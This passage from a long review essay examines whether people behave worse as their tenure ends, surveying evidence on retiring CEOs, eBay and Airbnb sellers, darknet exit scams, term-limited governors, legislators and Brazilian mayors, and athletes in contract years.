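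Career horizon, usually measured as distance from a normal retirement age, also gives mixed results. Cho and Kim (2017), in *Horizon problem and firm innovation*, used ten years of data on 681 American companies and found fewer breakthrough innovations under executives with short horizons. Joo, Georgakakis and Sidhu (2025), in *CEO career horizon and innovation*, instead found a U-shaped relationship, with innovation lowest at medium horizons and higher at both ends. They attribute this to a tension between short-term profit and the wish to leave a legacy. Studies of this kind compare different people, so Cazier's objection applies to them too.

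### Forecasts and accounts in the last year

An earnings forecast that an executive issues in her last year can be checked against actual earnings only after she has left. If it was too high, her successor has to explain the shortfall. Forecasts are therefore a cleaner test of last-period conduct than research budgets, because nobody knows the right amount to spend on research.

Cory Cassell and his colleagues studied 272 retirements of chief executives between 1997 and 2009, comparing earnings forecasts from the executives' final year with those from earlier years. The University of Arkansas' *CEOs Issue More Optimistic Earnings Forecasts in Terminal Year of Employment* reports that executives issued forecasts more often in their final year, and that these forecasts contained more good news and were more biased upward. The bias was stronger where the executive had larger equity incentives,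 and weaker where the company had stronger monitoring. Cassell thinks the executives aimed to raise the share price before selling their shares, and notes that American trading rules for executives loosen after they retire.

Part of the bias could have an innocent cause. New chief executives sometimes take large write-offs in their first year and blame the past, which would make an honest forecast by the previous executive look too high. But a successor's write-offs cannot explain why the retiring executives' forecasts were also more favorable when they issued them. It is also hard to find an innocent explanation for the link with equity incentives.

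Executives also time their news. Xu's summary of research with Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and Wang reports that chief executives release more optional news in months when their shares or options vest, and less in the months just before and after. The news is more positive than usual. Price and trading volume rise over about 16 days, and the effect fades within 31. The median chief executive sells all of the vesting shares within seven days. Executives don't have to be leaving to do this, and they repeat it whenever a selling date comes round.

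Selling overpriced shares mostly transfers money from buyer to seller, so it counts as horizon opportunism only if it causes a further loss, for instance by leading investors to put money into the wrong company.

The accounting evidence is messier. Accruals are entries that record income or costs at a different time from the cash. By booking a sale early, or setting aside too little for bad debts, an executive can raise this year's profit at the expense of a later year. Liu and Liu's review describes studies that disagree about whether departing executives do this:

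| Study | Executives | Accounting before departure |
|---|---|---|
| Kalyta (2009) | Retiring, with a pension that depends on company performance | Accruals that raise profit |
| Pourciau (1993) | Leaving in non-routine ways, for example after a dismissal | Accruals and write-offs that lower profit |
| Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) | Changes of chief executive | Lower accruals around the change |
| Wells (2002) | Australian chief executives, routine and non-routine departures | No sign of accruals that raise profit |

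Kalyta's result is the most useful because the effect depends on what the executive stood to gain. Only executives whose pensions rose with company performance inflated profits. Investors seem to have noticed, since share prices fell around their retirements and did not move around other retirements.

Yuhai Xuan found that chief executives managed earnings more aggressively in years when they were renegotiating their contracts. Their companies were more likely to meet or just beat analysts' forecasts, and released less bad news. The same executives also made better acquisitions in those years. *CEO Employment Contract Horizon and Financial Reporting Discretion* instead finds that executives overstate earnings more in the early part of their first contract. The proposed explanation is that the board learns most about a new executive in that period, so strong earnings then affect its opinion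 most. Both results suggest that executives want to impress a board, so they offer little evidence about people who will never face that board again.

### Boards that cut research on purpose

Ramanan and Gong doubt that retiring executives are sneaking research cuts past anybody. Research spending is public, so a board that disliked a cut could object to it or change the executive's pay. They suggest that shareholders themselves want research to fall, because a retiring executive can hide bad news about it. Their model works like this:

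1. A company starts a research project under the outgoing executive. Her successor will later decide how much effort to put into finishing it.
2. Before she leaves, she can find out privately how promising the project is. She may publish what she learns or keep quiet, but the model does not allow her to lie.
3. Good news raises the share price just before she sells, so she publishes good news and withholds bad news.
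4. The successor doesn't know what she knew, and may pour effort into a drug that will never work. An executive who was staying would bear that cost herself and would have no reason to keep quiet.
5. Her gain from silence grows with the size of the project. Shareholders foresee this and keep the project small.

Ramanan and Gong show that research would fall even if the retiring executive owned the whole company, because she would still sell it when she left. Buyers would expect her to hide bad news and would pay less for a company with a large, uncertain project. They argue for pay that depends less on the share price and more on direct measures of research.

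The paper's example is the drug company Eli Lilly. Late in 2007 it published favorable details about six drugs it planned to launch by 2011, and shortly afterwards its chief executive, Sidney Taurel, retired. Research spending fell from 20.75% of revenue in 2005 to 18.76% in 2007, then rose to 21.13% under his successor. This sequence fits the paper's model, but it fits the ordinary explanation based on bonuses just as well.

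The two accounts differ on what stock ownership should do. If executives cut research to protect their bonuses, owning more stock should restrain them, as Dechow and Sloan found. If shareholders cut it because they fear selective disclosure, executives' stock ownership should not help. Cassell found that executives with more equity at stake published rosier forecasts, which is evidence for the behavior that worries Ramanan and Gong. Cheng found that compensation committees paid retiring executives more when research spending rose, which is evidence against the idea that boards want less research. Nobody seems to have shown that a board cut a research budget because it distrusted what a departing executive would say about the research.

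### Where the results agree

Retirement by itself seems to have little effect on research budgets. Cazier found no cuts in a broad sample, using a method that deserves more weight than comparisons between older and younger executives. Dechow and Sloan may still be right about research-heavy industries, where there is most to cut, but their result is weak evidence about chief executives in general.

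When an executive can sell her shares matters more than when she leaves. In Ladika and Sautner's study, which comes closest to an experiment, executives cut investment even though most of them were not retiring. The theory of residual stake predicts this. An executive who must hold her shares for years after leaving has a reason to care about projects that pay off late, but if she can sell next month, she has a reason to raise the price before then. This would also explain why stock ownership restrains executives in some studies and tempts them in others.

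A board that wants to protect research when an executive leaves could therefore require her to keep her shares for longer than the projects take to pay out, or tie her pay directly to research, as the committees in Cheng's study seem to have done. Neither is likely to eliminate the problem. In the model of Marinovic and Varas (2019), *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, managers manipulate results more in their final years even under the best possible contract, which postpones much of their pay.

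There is little evidence that anyone lost more than the executive gained. Profits did not change as contracts ran out, and they rose after the illnesses and bereavements. Only the companies that sped up vesting did clearly worse, and the cuts in research spending may not be the only reason.

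## Online sellers before they leave a marketplace

Unlike a retiring chief executive, whose board can read the research budget and object to it, an online seller has no board, and many of her customers buy from her only once. She depends on a rating record that later customers can read, but if she is about to leave, she will have no later customers. Because marketplaces keep dated ratings, researchers can study the last sales of hundreds of sellers at once.

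### How a rating record disciplines a seller

*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2006) describes how ratings worked on eBay in the early 2000s. After each auction, the buyer could give the seller +1, 0 or −1 and add a comment. Anyone could see the seller's number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, the percentage of positive ratings, and all the comments, newest first.

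Buyers pay more to sellers with good records. In a field experiment that Cabral and Hortaçsu cite, Resnick and colleagues had an experienced seller offer identical postcards under his real name, which had 2,000 positive ratings and one negative, and under an assumed name with ten positive ratings and no negatives. Buyers paid 8% more when he sold under his real name.

Sales react as well. When a seller in Cabral and Hortaçsu's data received his first negative rating, his weekly sales went from growing by 7% to shrinking by 7%. Suppose the lamp seller from the earlier examples sells 100 lamps a week, earns 5 on each, and could save 40 by sending a scratched lamp as new. If the buyer's bad rating moved her sales from one growth rate to the other, its cost would depend on how long she meant to go on selling:

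| Weeks of trade left after the rating | Lamp sales lost | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 793 | 3,965 |
| 4 | 140 | 700 |
| 1 | 14 | 70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

No shop grows by 7% a week for long, so the top row is too high. The bottom rows matter more. With even one week of trade left, the seller loses more from a bad rating than she saves by cheating, so a clean record should keep her honest until very near the end.

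Ratings also take time to arrive. If delivery and the buyer's review together take two weeks, nothing a seller ships in her last two weeks can hurt her sales. Her last period is therefore at least as long as the delay between a sale and its rating.

A good record can also stop motivating a seller who has no plan to leave. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that later negative ratings hurt sales much less than the first one and arrived 25% faster. They explain this with a model in the tradition of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson's work on cooperation in finite games. In the model, a seller with a perfect record works hard to keep it. Once he has a negative rating, he has less reputation to protect, so a seller of the weaker type makes less effort, and his poorer service brings more negative ratings. In this account, the bad rating causes the careless service, and the seller may decide to leave only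 afterwards.

### The last 25 sales on eBay

Cabral and Hortaçsu collected their data between October 2002 and March 2003. They chose eBay auctions of four products that vary little from one seller to the next: a gold coin, a set of silver proof coins, an IBM laptop and a Beanie Baby teddy bear. Laptops and Beanie Babies were the two largest sources of complaints to the FBI about online auction fraud. They recorded the complete rating history of all 819 sellers. The median seller had 397 ratings, of which one was negative. Cabral and Hortaçsu counted neutral ratings as negative because eBay users seemed to read them that way.

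The researchers checked the sellers again later and counted as departed those who had made no sales in the previous 45 days. That group could include retired collectors, dealers banned by eBay, sellers taking a long break, and sellers who had abandoned an account with a damaged reputation to start again under a new name.

In the version of the study published in 2010, negative ratings made up an average of 4.38% of departing sellers' last 25 ratings, compared with 1.61% over their whole histories. The rate was nearly three times as high at the end, but about 96% of those last ratings were still not negative.

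In this study, the rate of bad ratings rose before exit by an average of 2.8 percentage points, or 172% of the starting rate. A 2026 paper incorrectly cites the study for "a 44% rise". The 44% comes from one of the 819 sellers, who got bad ratings on 11 of his last 25 sales. He may well have stopped sending people what they had paid for, although a fire in his storeroom could have led to the same ratings.

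Cabral and Hortaçsu say they do not separate sellers who planned to leave and let their service slip from sellers who left because of a bad run. Their other results give good reason to suspect bad runs. Sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and a seller whose sales shrink after a negative rating has an obvious reason to give up.

### The same rise with constant service

Bad luck alone could produce the whole rise, as it did for the earlier seller who quit after an unlucky month. Suppose that no seller's service ever changes and that every sale has a 1.61% chance of a bad rating. Suppose also that of every 100 sellers who leave, 43 quit as soon as two of their last 25 sales have brought bad ratings, and the other 57 leave for unrelated reasons, such as a new job.

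The 43 discouraged sellers leave with 2 bad ratings in 25, or 8%. The other 57 average the usual 1.61%. The average across all 100 is 0.43 × 8% + 0.57 × 1.61%, or about 4.4%, which matches the 4.38% in the eBay data.

If 1.61% of sales get a bad rating, about 6 in every 100 stretches of 25 sales contain two or more bad ratings. A seller with 397 sales has roughly a four-in-five chance of at least one such stretch, so most sellers of ordinary size would eventually have a run that could prompt them to quit.

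The example doesn't depend much on sellers quitting after exactly two bad ratings. If discouraged sellers wait for three bad ratings in 25, or 12%, they need to make up only 27% of leavers to produce the same average. If only 20% of leavers quit after two bad ratings, the average is 2.9%, and bad luck accounts for a little under half of the rise.

Nobody knows how many eBay sellers quit in this way. The 4.38% is compatible with serious cheating by a few sellers, slightly worse service from many, or no change in anyone's service, so researchers who cite it as a measure of last-period cheating are reading too much into it.

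### Better service or fewer bad sellers

Other eBay studies have tried to separate moral hazard from adverse selection. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. Adverse selection occurs when bad sellers do business among good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. If moral hazard is strong on eBay, the same seller should behave worse when ratings threaten him less. If adverse selection explains most of the bad service, ratings work mainly by driving out sellers who were bad from the start.

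In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Buyers had been reluctant to complain because sellers could retaliate, so the change made it safer to report bad service. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers were more satisfied afterwards but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. They concluded that existing sellers had started to try harder.

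*Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) also studied eBay and attributed much more to weaker sellers losing business. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a count of departures would miss a careless seller who lost most of his customers but kept his shop open.

Both findings matter for the last 25 sales. If sellers try harder when ratings threaten them more, some will probably try less hard when ratings no longer threaten them. If weak sellers also lose business, selection will make the leavers' records look worse. The rise on eBay probably comes from both effects, but we can't tell from either study how much each contributes, because neither followed sellers who knew they were about to leave.

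Ratings can quickly separate good sellers from poor ones. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) models how buyers learn from ratings and fits the model to eBay. In the fitted model, ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions. A poor seller therefore has little time to profit before buyers find out, and may leave the marketplace soon afterward.

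Hui and colleagues' model also raises a problem for using ratings to measure conduct. In the model, a buyer leaves a rating if she learned enough from the purchase to make the effort worthwhile. A scratched lamp from a shop with a perfect record surprises her more than one from a shop with a poor record, so she is more likely to report it. Cabral and Hortaçsu instead assume that the chance of a rating stays about the same. If the model is right, ratings may exaggerate a good seller's late lapses relative to a bad seller's.

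### Airbnb hosts whom Los Angeles forced out

A cleaner test needs sellers who had to leave for reasons unrelated to their ratings. Los Angeles created such a group when it restricted short-term rentals through Airbnb and similar sites. According to Wachsmuth (2022), the city's Home-Sharing Ordinance allows rentals of fewer than 31 days only in the host's principal residence and forbids them in rent-stabilized homes. The city scheduled enforcement to begin in November 2019. A host who rented out a second apartment to tourists could see that her business would soon be illegal, whatever her ratings.

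Belletti, Pronkina and Rossi (2024), in *Rating Systems and the End-Game Effect*, studied hosts who left Airbnb because of this rule. Guests rate several aspects of a stay separately. The researchers used the ratings for check-in, communication and cleanliness to measure the host's effort, and the rating for location as a baseline, since hosts can't change the location.

The subtraction works as in the postal strike example, but with two ratings of the same host. If her cleanliness rating falls by 0.20 stars after the city announces the rule and her location rating falls by 0.05, the estimated drop in her effort is 0.15 stars. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

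Ratings for effort fell relative to ratings for location, both after the announcement and while the city was implementing the rule. The abstract reports that the fall was statistically significant but does not give its size. A fall that chance would rarely produce may still be so small that guests hardly notice it, particularly if the sample is large.

In an earlier summary, Belletti reports a further check comparing hosts in Los Angeles with hosts in neighboring cities. Ratings for effort fell significantly in this comparison too. A heat wave or a slow tourist season would have affected the whole region, so neither is likely to explain the result.

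The fall is hard to explain by bad luck or a bad reputation. The city chose the date without looking at anyone's ratings, and hosts who had always been careless would not show a fall.

However, Belletti and colleagues selected hosts who actually left, and some of them might have been leaving anyway. Hosts' effort also tends to decline over time. *Reputation for What?*, an earlier study of Airbnb, used the wording of guests' comments to separate the host's behavior from the qualities of the home. It found that effort is highest during the first reviews and then declines steadily until the host leaves. A simple comparison of early and late stays would mistake this decline for a reaction to the law. Belletti and colleagues reduce the problem by tracking ratings around the date of the announcement and by using hosts in other cities who had been in business for about as long.

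Orderly wind-down is also a weak explanation. A host who is closing in two months has good reason not to buy a new sofa, because she won't use it for long enough. But Saturday's guest gets the full benefit of a bathroom she cleans on Friday, so the cleaning is just as worthwhile when she is about to close. The same is true of answering messages and handing over keys on time.

The hosts may not have chosen to make less effort, though. Ratings would also fall if hosts were busy looking for long-term tenants, as some probably were, or if cleaners took other jobs when they heard the work was ending. Horizon opportunism also requires that guests lost more than hosts saved. That isn't certain, although an hour of skipped cleaning can easily spoil a weekend that cost a guest several hundred dollars.

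Belletti summarizes a later version of the paper on her website, in *Research*. In that version, hosts with stronger reputations or longer review histories reduced their effort more. This fits the idea that a good reputation works as a bond, since a host whose high ratings brought in many bookings would have worked hard to protect them and so had more effort to withdraw when the bookings were about to stop. Another possible explanation is that a host with 4.9 stars has further to fall than a host with 3.5. And if Airbnb guests resemble the buyers in Hui and colleagues' model, a dirty kitchen would also be more likely to draw a review in a highly rated apartment than in a lower-rated one.

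The drop was smaller where nearby listings had high ratings. Belletti and colleagues argue that a poor review hurts a host more when guests have good alternatives nearby, even shortly before the host leaves. This explanation only holds if hosts still had some bookings to win before they left, so their last period had probably not fully begun. In *Scientific Articles*, his list of publications, Rossi summarizes a related 2024 finding that more local competition on Airbnb strengthens hosts' incentives to invest in their reputations.

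The Airbnb study had not yet appeared in a journal when Belletti (2025) listed it as resubmitted to *Marketing Science*, which had rejected an earlier version but invited a new one. Even so, it is much better evidence than the eBay comparison that an approaching end changes how sellers behave. The eBay study measures the size of a difference but doesn't establish its cause. The Airbnb study makes a fairly convincing case that the approaching end caused the fall it reports, but that fall may be small. The two results therefore can't be combined to show that an approaching end triples bad service.

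### Exit scams on darknet markets

Darknet markets are websites that people reach through software that hides their identity, mostly to trade illegal drugs for cryptocurrency. Buyers can't sue and seldom know the seller's real name. An exit scam there is a simple last-period fraud in which a seller with a good record keeps accepting payments, ships nothing and disappears.

As on eBay, poor ratings among departing drug sellers don't prove fraud. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) models sellers who each have a fixed quality that only they know. Buyers see a seller's rating, and their beliefs about his quality determine his price and sales. In every period he also faces a random cost and decides whether to leave for good. If a well-rated seller earns 50 in a week and a badly rated one earns 10, an unexpected cost of 20 may lead the badly rated seller to leave but not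 the other. Leavers would therefore have worse ratings than stayers even though nobody's quality changes. Buyers can also treat a seller's staying as some evidence of his quality.

The operators of a market can run an exit scam too, and for much larger sums. Many markets hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. An operator who charges a 4% fee and holds each payment for 14 days always has 14 days of customers' spending, which equals 350 days of fees. If he thinks there is a 1-in-200 chance each day that the police will shut him down, he can expect only about 200 more days of fees. Stealing the escrow then pays better than running the market honestly, unless he expects the market to grow a lot.

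In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest darknet markets, closed the site and disappeared with their customers' money. A run of bad ratings had not pushed them out. This one case doesn't show how often operators take customers' money and leave.

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) follows the many Evolution sellers who moved to a rival market, Agora, where they had to build up new records. Before Evolution closed, the largest group had ratings of 99.5 or above, which put them in the top half of all sellers. In the following month, the largest group had ratings of 93 to 93.5, in the bottom 15%. Their sales also fell, while those of established Agora sellers kept growing as before. Some of the newcomers may have served customers badly because they had lost money in the theft, but much of the fall probably came from losing their old records.

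A drug seller's record can therefore become worthless overnight through no fault of his own, so it should give him less reason to deal honestly than an eBay seller's record does. Yet half of these sellers had a rating of 99.5 or higher. Even if buyers rated generously, most of the sellers seem to have delivered what they promised for as long as they stayed, though any of them could have taken a week's payments and disappeared.

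## Governors and legislators in their final term

Term limits remove good and bad governors alike on a date fixed before the final term began, whereas most online sellers choose when to close and retiring chief executives can often negotiate their dates. But a governor in a second term has already won re-election, so selection can still hide a decline in conduct, as it did with the invented mayors.

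American states suit this research because their term-limit rules differ. *How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) lists the rules for governors in 48 states between 1970 and 2000. Thirteen states had no limit, sixteen allowed two terms throughout, Virginia allowed one, and the other eighteen changed their rules. Researchers can therefore compare governors who could run again with governors of the same state who could not.

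A last term may lead an official to put less effort into work such as attending votes, drafting bills or keeping costs down. It may also lead her to change which policies she supports. Any official saves time and trouble by working less. But voting against a bill takes no more work than voting for it, so she gains by changing position only if she had been hiding her real views to win votes.

### Taxes and spending under governors

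Besley and Case studied American governors from 1950 to 1986 in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995). Taxes and spending were higher when a term limit prevented the governor from running again. The increases were small, 1% to 2% of the average according to List and Sturm.

The increases appeared under Democratic governors but not under Republicans, which suggests that final-term governors had not simply stopped watching costs. A likelier explanation is that some Democrats had always wanted a larger state government, had held back for fear of losing votes, and changed their position once they no longer needed those votes. Besley and Case also found signs that the Democratic party suffered at the polls afterwards. A party has later elections to contest, so it has good reason to restrain its governors, but it has little hold over one who wants no further office.

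In a 2003 paper, Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s and found that the effect of term limits had gradually faded. They suspected that they had left out an important factor.

Alt and colleagues think the missing factor was the length of the limit. More than half of the term-limited governors in the original data could serve only one term, so voters had no chance to reject them as incumbents. By the 1990s most term-limited governors were in their second term, so they had won re-election and had years of experience in the job.

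To test this, Alt and colleagues used 14 states that switched from a one-term to a two-term limit, with data from 1950 to 2000. They compared two groups with first-term governors who could not run again:

| Governor | State spending per person | Taxes per person | Cost of borrowing | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term, can run again | 4.7% lower | 3.8% lower | 5.8 basis points lower | 0.66 points higher |
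| Second term, cannot run again | 4.0% lower | 3.0% lower | 6.8 basis points lower | 0.45 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The first row shows the effect of the prospect of re-election, because both groups of governors are in their first term. The second row shows the effect of having been re-elected and gained experience, because neither group can run again. The two effects are about the same size and nearly cancel out in a state with a two-term limit. Final-term governors there spend only about 0.7% more than first-term governors, so a researcher who compared the two groups would probably conclude that the last term makes no difference.

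A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a reduction of 5.8 basis points would save a state with a billion dollars of debt about 580,000 dollars a year. The growth figure is much larger in practical terms, about a quarter of the average growth rate in these states, which seems implausibly large for the effect of a governor's effort.

Some states may have changed their rules to keep a popular governor, which would bias the comparison in favor of governors who could run again. The results held when Alt and colleagues excluded governors who were in office when the rules changed, and the gap in borrowing costs rose to 14 basis points. A two-term limit might also attract more capable candidates. Governors had more prior political experience after the change, but the increase was less than two years and could have been due to chance.

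A second comparison, between states with two-term limits and states with none, gave weaker results. States whose second-term governors could not run again paid 12 basis points more to borrow than states whose second-term governors could. Their taxes were about 3% higher, though this was only marginally significant, and their spending and growth were not reliably different. Borrowing costs are therefore the only measure that looks clearly worse in a last term in both comparisons.

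Borrowing costs are also easier to interpret than taxes and spending. Alt and colleagues count low taxes and spending as good performance, partly because voters tend to punish governors who raise them quickly. But a governor who raises taxes in her last term to repair schools may be working as hard as ever. Paying more interest on the same debt, by contrast, does nothing for a state's residents.

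### Environmental budgets

List and Sturm studied state spending on fish and game, forests, parks and other natural resources, which makes up about 1.8% of all state spending. Most voters ignore it when they choose a governor, but a few care about it more than anything else, and their votes may decide a close election. In List and Sturm's model, a governor who privately dislikes environmental programs may therefore fund them in her first term to win these voters, and stop once she can't run again.

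The model predicts that final-term governors will cut environmental spending where environmentalists are numerous and raise it elsewhere, because some governors elsewhere had been holding it down to please the other side. To test this, List and Sturm classed as green the eight states with the highest share of residents in Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. The percentages below are relative to average spending in all states:

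| States | Change when the governor cannot run again | Change where the governor had only just won |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | +3% | +6% |
| Eight green states | −6% | −20% |
| The other forty | +4% | +9% |

The changes disappeared for governors who had won about two-thirds of the vote. A governor that popular has no need to court environmentalists in her first term, so she has nothing to reverse in her second. This is good evidence that the other governors were dropping positions they had taken only to win votes, since fatigue or loss of interest would have affected popular governors as well.

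The estimate for green states is less reliable than the one for other states. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Hampshire and Vermont had no term limit in these years, so the estimate comes from the governors of California, Colorado, Maine and Oregon, and California and Colorado adopted their limits only in 1990. When List and Sturm classed ten states as green instead of eight, the difference between green and other states was no longer statistically significant. The increase in the other states appeared in nearly every version of their analysis.

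These governors mostly moved money between programs and left the size of the budget alone. Whether that harmed anyone depends on whose preferences count. A final-term governor in Maine who cuts the parks budget defects against the environmentalists who voted for her to protect it, but she may please a majority who would rather spend the money on roads. Because the cut could easily benefit the state, it does not meet the cost condition for horizon opportunism.

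Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a two-term limit can make voters better off. A governor who might stay for twenty years has a strong reason to fake agreement with voters at the start. If she can win only one more term, faking is worth less to her, so more governors whom voters would dislike reveal their views early and lose re-election. On this argument, the limit brings some insincerity in final terms but reduces it in first terms.

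### Corruption among Brazilian mayors

Brazilian mayors may serve at most two terms in a row. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used government audit reports to compare corruption among mayors who could run again and mayors who could not. Those who could run again misappropriated 27% less money, which means final-term mayors took about 37% more than the others.

The gap was larger in places where residents had less access to information and where the courts were less likely to punish a corrupt mayor. The theory of residual stake predicts this. A court can still convict a mayor after she leaves office, so the threat of prison deters some corruption even when she can no longer lose an election.

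To reduce selection bias, Ferraz and Finan also compared mayors who had narrowly won a second term with mayors who had narrowly won a first term and later won another. Both groups were therefore good enough to win twice. They still differ slightly, because one group barely won its first election and the other its second. It is unclear which way this would bias the result, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

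### Attendance and bills in state legislatures

Legislators are easier to study than governors because there are many more of them, and a state that allows three or four terms lets researchers observe the same person several times before the last one. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, collected roughly 780,000 bills and more than 16 million individual votes from state legislatures with term limits. They measured how each legislator's behavior changed between earlier terms and the final one, and compared that with the change among colleagues who could still run for reelection.

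The version published in 2022 gives these estimates for final terms:

| Measure | Usual level | Change in the final term |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded votes missed | about 10% | 2.7 percentage points more |
| Bills sponsored | 27 | 1.3 to 1.6 fewer |
| Committee score | 3.8 | about 0.3 lower |

The committee score gives a legislator one point for each committee she belongs to, two if she is vice chair and three if she is chair. The fall of 0.3 equals three legislators in ten each giving up one ordinary seat. Missed votes rose by about a quarter, while bills and committee work fell by 5% to 8%.

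Legislators who can still run for reelection are usually newer than those in their final term and may still be learning the job. If they are improving quickly, a final-term legislator whose performance stays the same will appear to decline. Fouirnaies and Hall's estimates of the decline shrank in some comparisons that held experience constant, but they did not disappear. The estimated decline was larger when the comparison group was legislators in New York and Texas, who have no term limits.

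Part of the decline may be orderly wind-down. Sponsors often have to reintroduce a failed bill the next year, so a departing legislator has good reason to start fewer. Party leaders also influence committee assignments and may prefer to train members who will return, so a departing legislator's committee score could fall even if they wanted to work as hard as ever.

Missed votes are harder to excuse, because a vote on a budget counts just as much when the legislator is about to leave office. Similarly, an Airbnb guest benefits fully from a clean bathroom even if the host is about to close.

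But the harm is probably slight. In a chamber that holds 1,000 recorded votes in a term, a final-term legislator would miss 27 more than usual, and one absent member rarely changes the outcome. Legislators almost certainly miss these extra votes because their time in office is ending, but there is no evidence that the absences harm constituents more than they benefit the legislators.

Less effort from legislators can even help the public. Aidt reports in *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* that legislators in seven states brought less state money to their districts when they could not run again. The tendency was weaker in states with many districts. Suppose a project costs the state 100 and is worth 60 to one district, and 50 districts share the cost equally. The district pays 2 and gets 60, so a legislator who wants its votes will fight for the project, although the state as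 a whole loses 40. If she can't run again and doesn't pursue the project, her district is 58 worse off and the other districts are 98 better off.

### Looking for the next job

A legislator who misses votes in her last year may be interviewing for another job. Her constituents lose her vote whatever the reason, but if job searches cause most absences, a longer notice period or severance pay could reduce them, and the absences are weak evidence of how people behave once nobody can punish them.

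Fouirnaies and Hall found the largest declines among legislators who never sought office again, so time spent campaigning for another office can't be the main explanation. Legislators who do run again are busier, but they still have a reason to attend, because a rival can use a poor attendance record against them. A brief on The Society Pages, a social science website, similarly argues that abstention may depend more on future career goals than on term limits alone.

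This does not settle the matter, because a legislator who becomes a lobbyist or returns to her law firm never seeks office again either, and she may have spent her last spring arranging the move. She might also have been losing interest in politics anyway. A better test would compare legislators who retired from work altogether with those who took new jobs outside politics. If the retired ones missed just as many extra votes, job-hunting could not be the reason.

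### How departing legislators vote

The United States Congress has no term limits, so research on it began with members who retired by choice. According to Alt and colleagues, Vanbeek (1991) and Lott and Bronars (1993) found that retiring members voted less often, but found no statistically significant change in how they voted. Figlio (1995), Tien (2001) and Snyder and Ting (2003), however, found that members voted more in line with their own views in their final term.

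Rothenberg and Sanders (2000), in *Severing the Electoral Connection*, also reported that departing members of the House changed how they voted. Carson, Crespin, Jenkins and Vander Wielen (2004) found no such change when they repeated the analysis with a fuller sample and a different statistical model, so any effect was probably small.

Members of Congress also choose when to retire, so illness could explain both their missed votes and their retirement. Attendance also fell among state legislators forced out by term limits, which is better evidence because they did not choose when to leave.

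Fouirnaies and Hall found no sign that the state legislators changed their positions. They placed each legislator on a liberal-to-conservative scale by comparing her votes with her colleagues', and final-term legislators became neither more extreme nor more moderate on average. They also found no clear pattern in more than 80,000 ratings by interest groups on subjects such as abortion, guns, taxes and the environment.

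An average can hide changes in opposite directions. In List and Sturm's study, a 6% cut in green states and a 4% rise elsewhere produced an average of only +3%. If some legislators became more extreme in their last term and a similar number became more moderate, the average change would be close to zero even though many had been pretending. The ratings on separate subjects make this less likely, but changes could still cancel out there if legislators of one party moved in both directions.

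Still, the simplest reading is that most legislators had been voting as they wanted all along. This could be due to sorting, in which a conservative district elects a conservative who needs no pressure to vote like one. Or legislators may never have had to hide their views, because few people know how a state legislator votes. In either case, they had nothing to gain by changing their votes in their last term. Governors changed their environmental budgets because some had been acting against their own views, which they did only where the election was close enough to make it worthwhile.

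So if a district wants a departing member to keep voting as it would like, it has to elect somebody who already agrees with it. That won't ensure that she shows up to vote, however. To encourage attendance, the legislature could deduct pay for missed votes, which would work as well in her last month as in her first.

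## Athletes and fixed-term workers before and after renewal

A legislator in her last term knows that voters will not judge her again. A basketball player in the last season of his contract, however, is about to have every team in the league decide whether to sign him and for how much. Sports writers call this season the contract year, and many fans believe that players try hardest in it and ease off once they have signed. The term also fits the last year of any other fixed-term contract, such as a temporary office job.

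If the fans are right, the approaching end improves conduct, and the slack comes when the end is furthest away.

### Effort that can change the decision

Suppose a baseball player can spend the winter training or resting. Training would be as unpleasant to him as losing $200,000. A new contract would leave him $10 million better off than his next-best option. Training is therefore worthwhile if it raises his chance of getting the contract by more than 2 percentage points.

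More formally, let e be his effort, c(e) its cost to him, q(e) his chance of getting the contract, and V what the contract is worth to him. He adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it brings in:

c′(e) = q′(e) × V

Here c′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort, and q′(e) is the amount by which that unit raises his chance of a contract. His effort depends on q′(e), the chance that trying harder changes the decision, and not on how likely renewal is. If his team has already decided to keep him, or to drop him, q′(e) is zero and he may as well rest. (In practice a good season also raises the salary, so even a star has something to gain.)

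In the first year of a five-year contract, extra training does little for an athlete's next contract, because teams will mostly look at later seasons. The effect grows as the current contract runs down, is largest in the final year, and drops to almost nothing once he signs the next one. His effort should therefore rise until he signs and then fall, and it should go into whatever teams look at when they choose.

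### Baseball and the lucky season

Lehn (1982), in *Property Rights, Risk Sharing, and Player Disability in Major League Baseball*, found that players with more years left on their contracts spent more days on the disabled list, the official list of injured players. Scoggins recounts this result in *Shirking or stochastic productivity in major league baseball*. The finding could mean that players with guaranteed pay take longer to recover than they need.

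But clubs may want players on new long contracts to rest. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Offseason Contract Extensions on Short-Term Player Performance*, teams often encourage them to protect their health, and a 2002 study by Maxcy, Fort and Krautmann suggests that pitchers with nagging injuries are more likely to go on the injured list under a long contract. If a pitcher with four years left rests a sore shoulder, his club misses him for a few games but may avoid losing him for a season. A pitcher in the last year of his contract has a reason to play through the pain, and if the injury gets worse, his next club may bear the loss.

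Anthony Krautmann doubted that players slacken after signing. In 1990 he studied 110 players, excluding pitchers, who had signed contracts of five years or more between 1977 and 1983. He measured their performance by slugging average, the number of bases a hitter gains per official turn at bat, and argued that it varies so much from season to season that luck could explain the apparent slack. Reggie Jackson, for example, averaged .486 over his career, but his seasons ranged from .340 to .608.

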